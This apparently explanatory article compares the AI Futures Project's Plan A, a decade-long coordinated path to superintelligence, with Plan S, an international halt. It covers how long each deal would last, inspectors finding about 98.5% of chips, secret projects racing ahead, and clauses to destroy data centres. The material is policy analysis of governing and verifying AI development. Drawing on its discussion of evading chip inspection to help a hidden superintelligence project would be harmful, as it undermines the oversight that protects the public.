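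Some of the disagreement over the two plans is about which would last longer. The AI Futures Project thinks even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so", according to a passage quoted in *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide to the proposal. Plan A is meant to take about ten years from the start of the deal to superintelligence. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

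Eli Lifland, who also worked on the plan, estimates more exactly that an international slowdown or pause has a roughly 35 to 40% chance of ending or becoming badly impaired within five years. His uncertainty is wide, and he guesses that the risk is higher under Plan S. A deal that faced a 35 to 40% risk in every five-year period would have only a 5 to 8% chance of lasting thirty years. This is probably too pessimistic, because the risk might fall once a deal had survived its early years, but it shows that to last thirty years, a halt would have to be much more durable than Lifland expects.

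These estimates have little to do with voters who miss economic growth. Alexander points to arms control treaties, including the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and the START agreements between Washington and Moscow, which held for decades before they lapsed in 2026. Those agreements ended mainly because of rivalry between governments, and few citizens had expected more warheads to raise their incomes. He also worries about cheating. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of AI chips, and calculates that a secret project using the rest could become dangerous after somewhat more than ten years.

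Economic pressure plays a smaller part in the argument. McCluskey, who largely endorses Plan A, thinks Plan S would probably be less stable because growth would be much slower. Mowshowitz likewise attributes the preference for Plan A partly to the need to keep moving forward and give people "a dividend of sorts". But that dividend comes from an economy that doubles every year, and no halt could offer that growth.

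Fast growth wouldn't win over companies or governments that want to stay ahead, since they gain little from growth their rivals share. *Executive summary* says the AI Futures Project expects the leading AI companies to oppose Plan A strongly because they would have to publish their methods and let rivals catch up. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the US government would reject the same terms because they give so much to China.

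Plan A would also build up computing power much faster than a halt would. Tom Davidson warns in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that more and more companies and countries would acquire enough chips and software to reach superintelligence very quickly. A secret project might do so within a week, and anyone who feared that a rival was about to try would be tempted to go first.

Under the AI Futures Project's proposed deal, governments would destroy the data centres built since it began if it broke down, which would return each country to roughly the computing power it had at the start. To make this easier, American companies would put new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese companies would put theirs in Canada. Larsen concedes that building so many data centres is wise only if inspection and destruction both work reliably and secret projects are a serious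 threat. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says he would also be happy with a version that banned new data centres and let algorithms improve, but he notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

Supporters of a shutdown think the AI Futures Project is too pessimistic about one. Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that Plan A would work as written and says Plan S "has a shot". A ban on training is also simpler to run than a ceiling that officials must keep raising by the right amount. Kokotajlo admits that nobody knows which plan governments would find easier to accept after a few more years of AI progress, and says he might switch to something like Plan S if it proved more stable.

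Voters under a halt might complain that life was improving too slowly, but Plan A could also create political pressure, because many voters would demand that their government slow the changes down. By 2036–37 in its scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Kokotajlo expects people to enjoy the wealth but to find the changes "very bewildering and scary". McCluskey suspects that Democrats would ask for a strict limit on robots to protect jobs, and Republicans for a loose one to create wealth.
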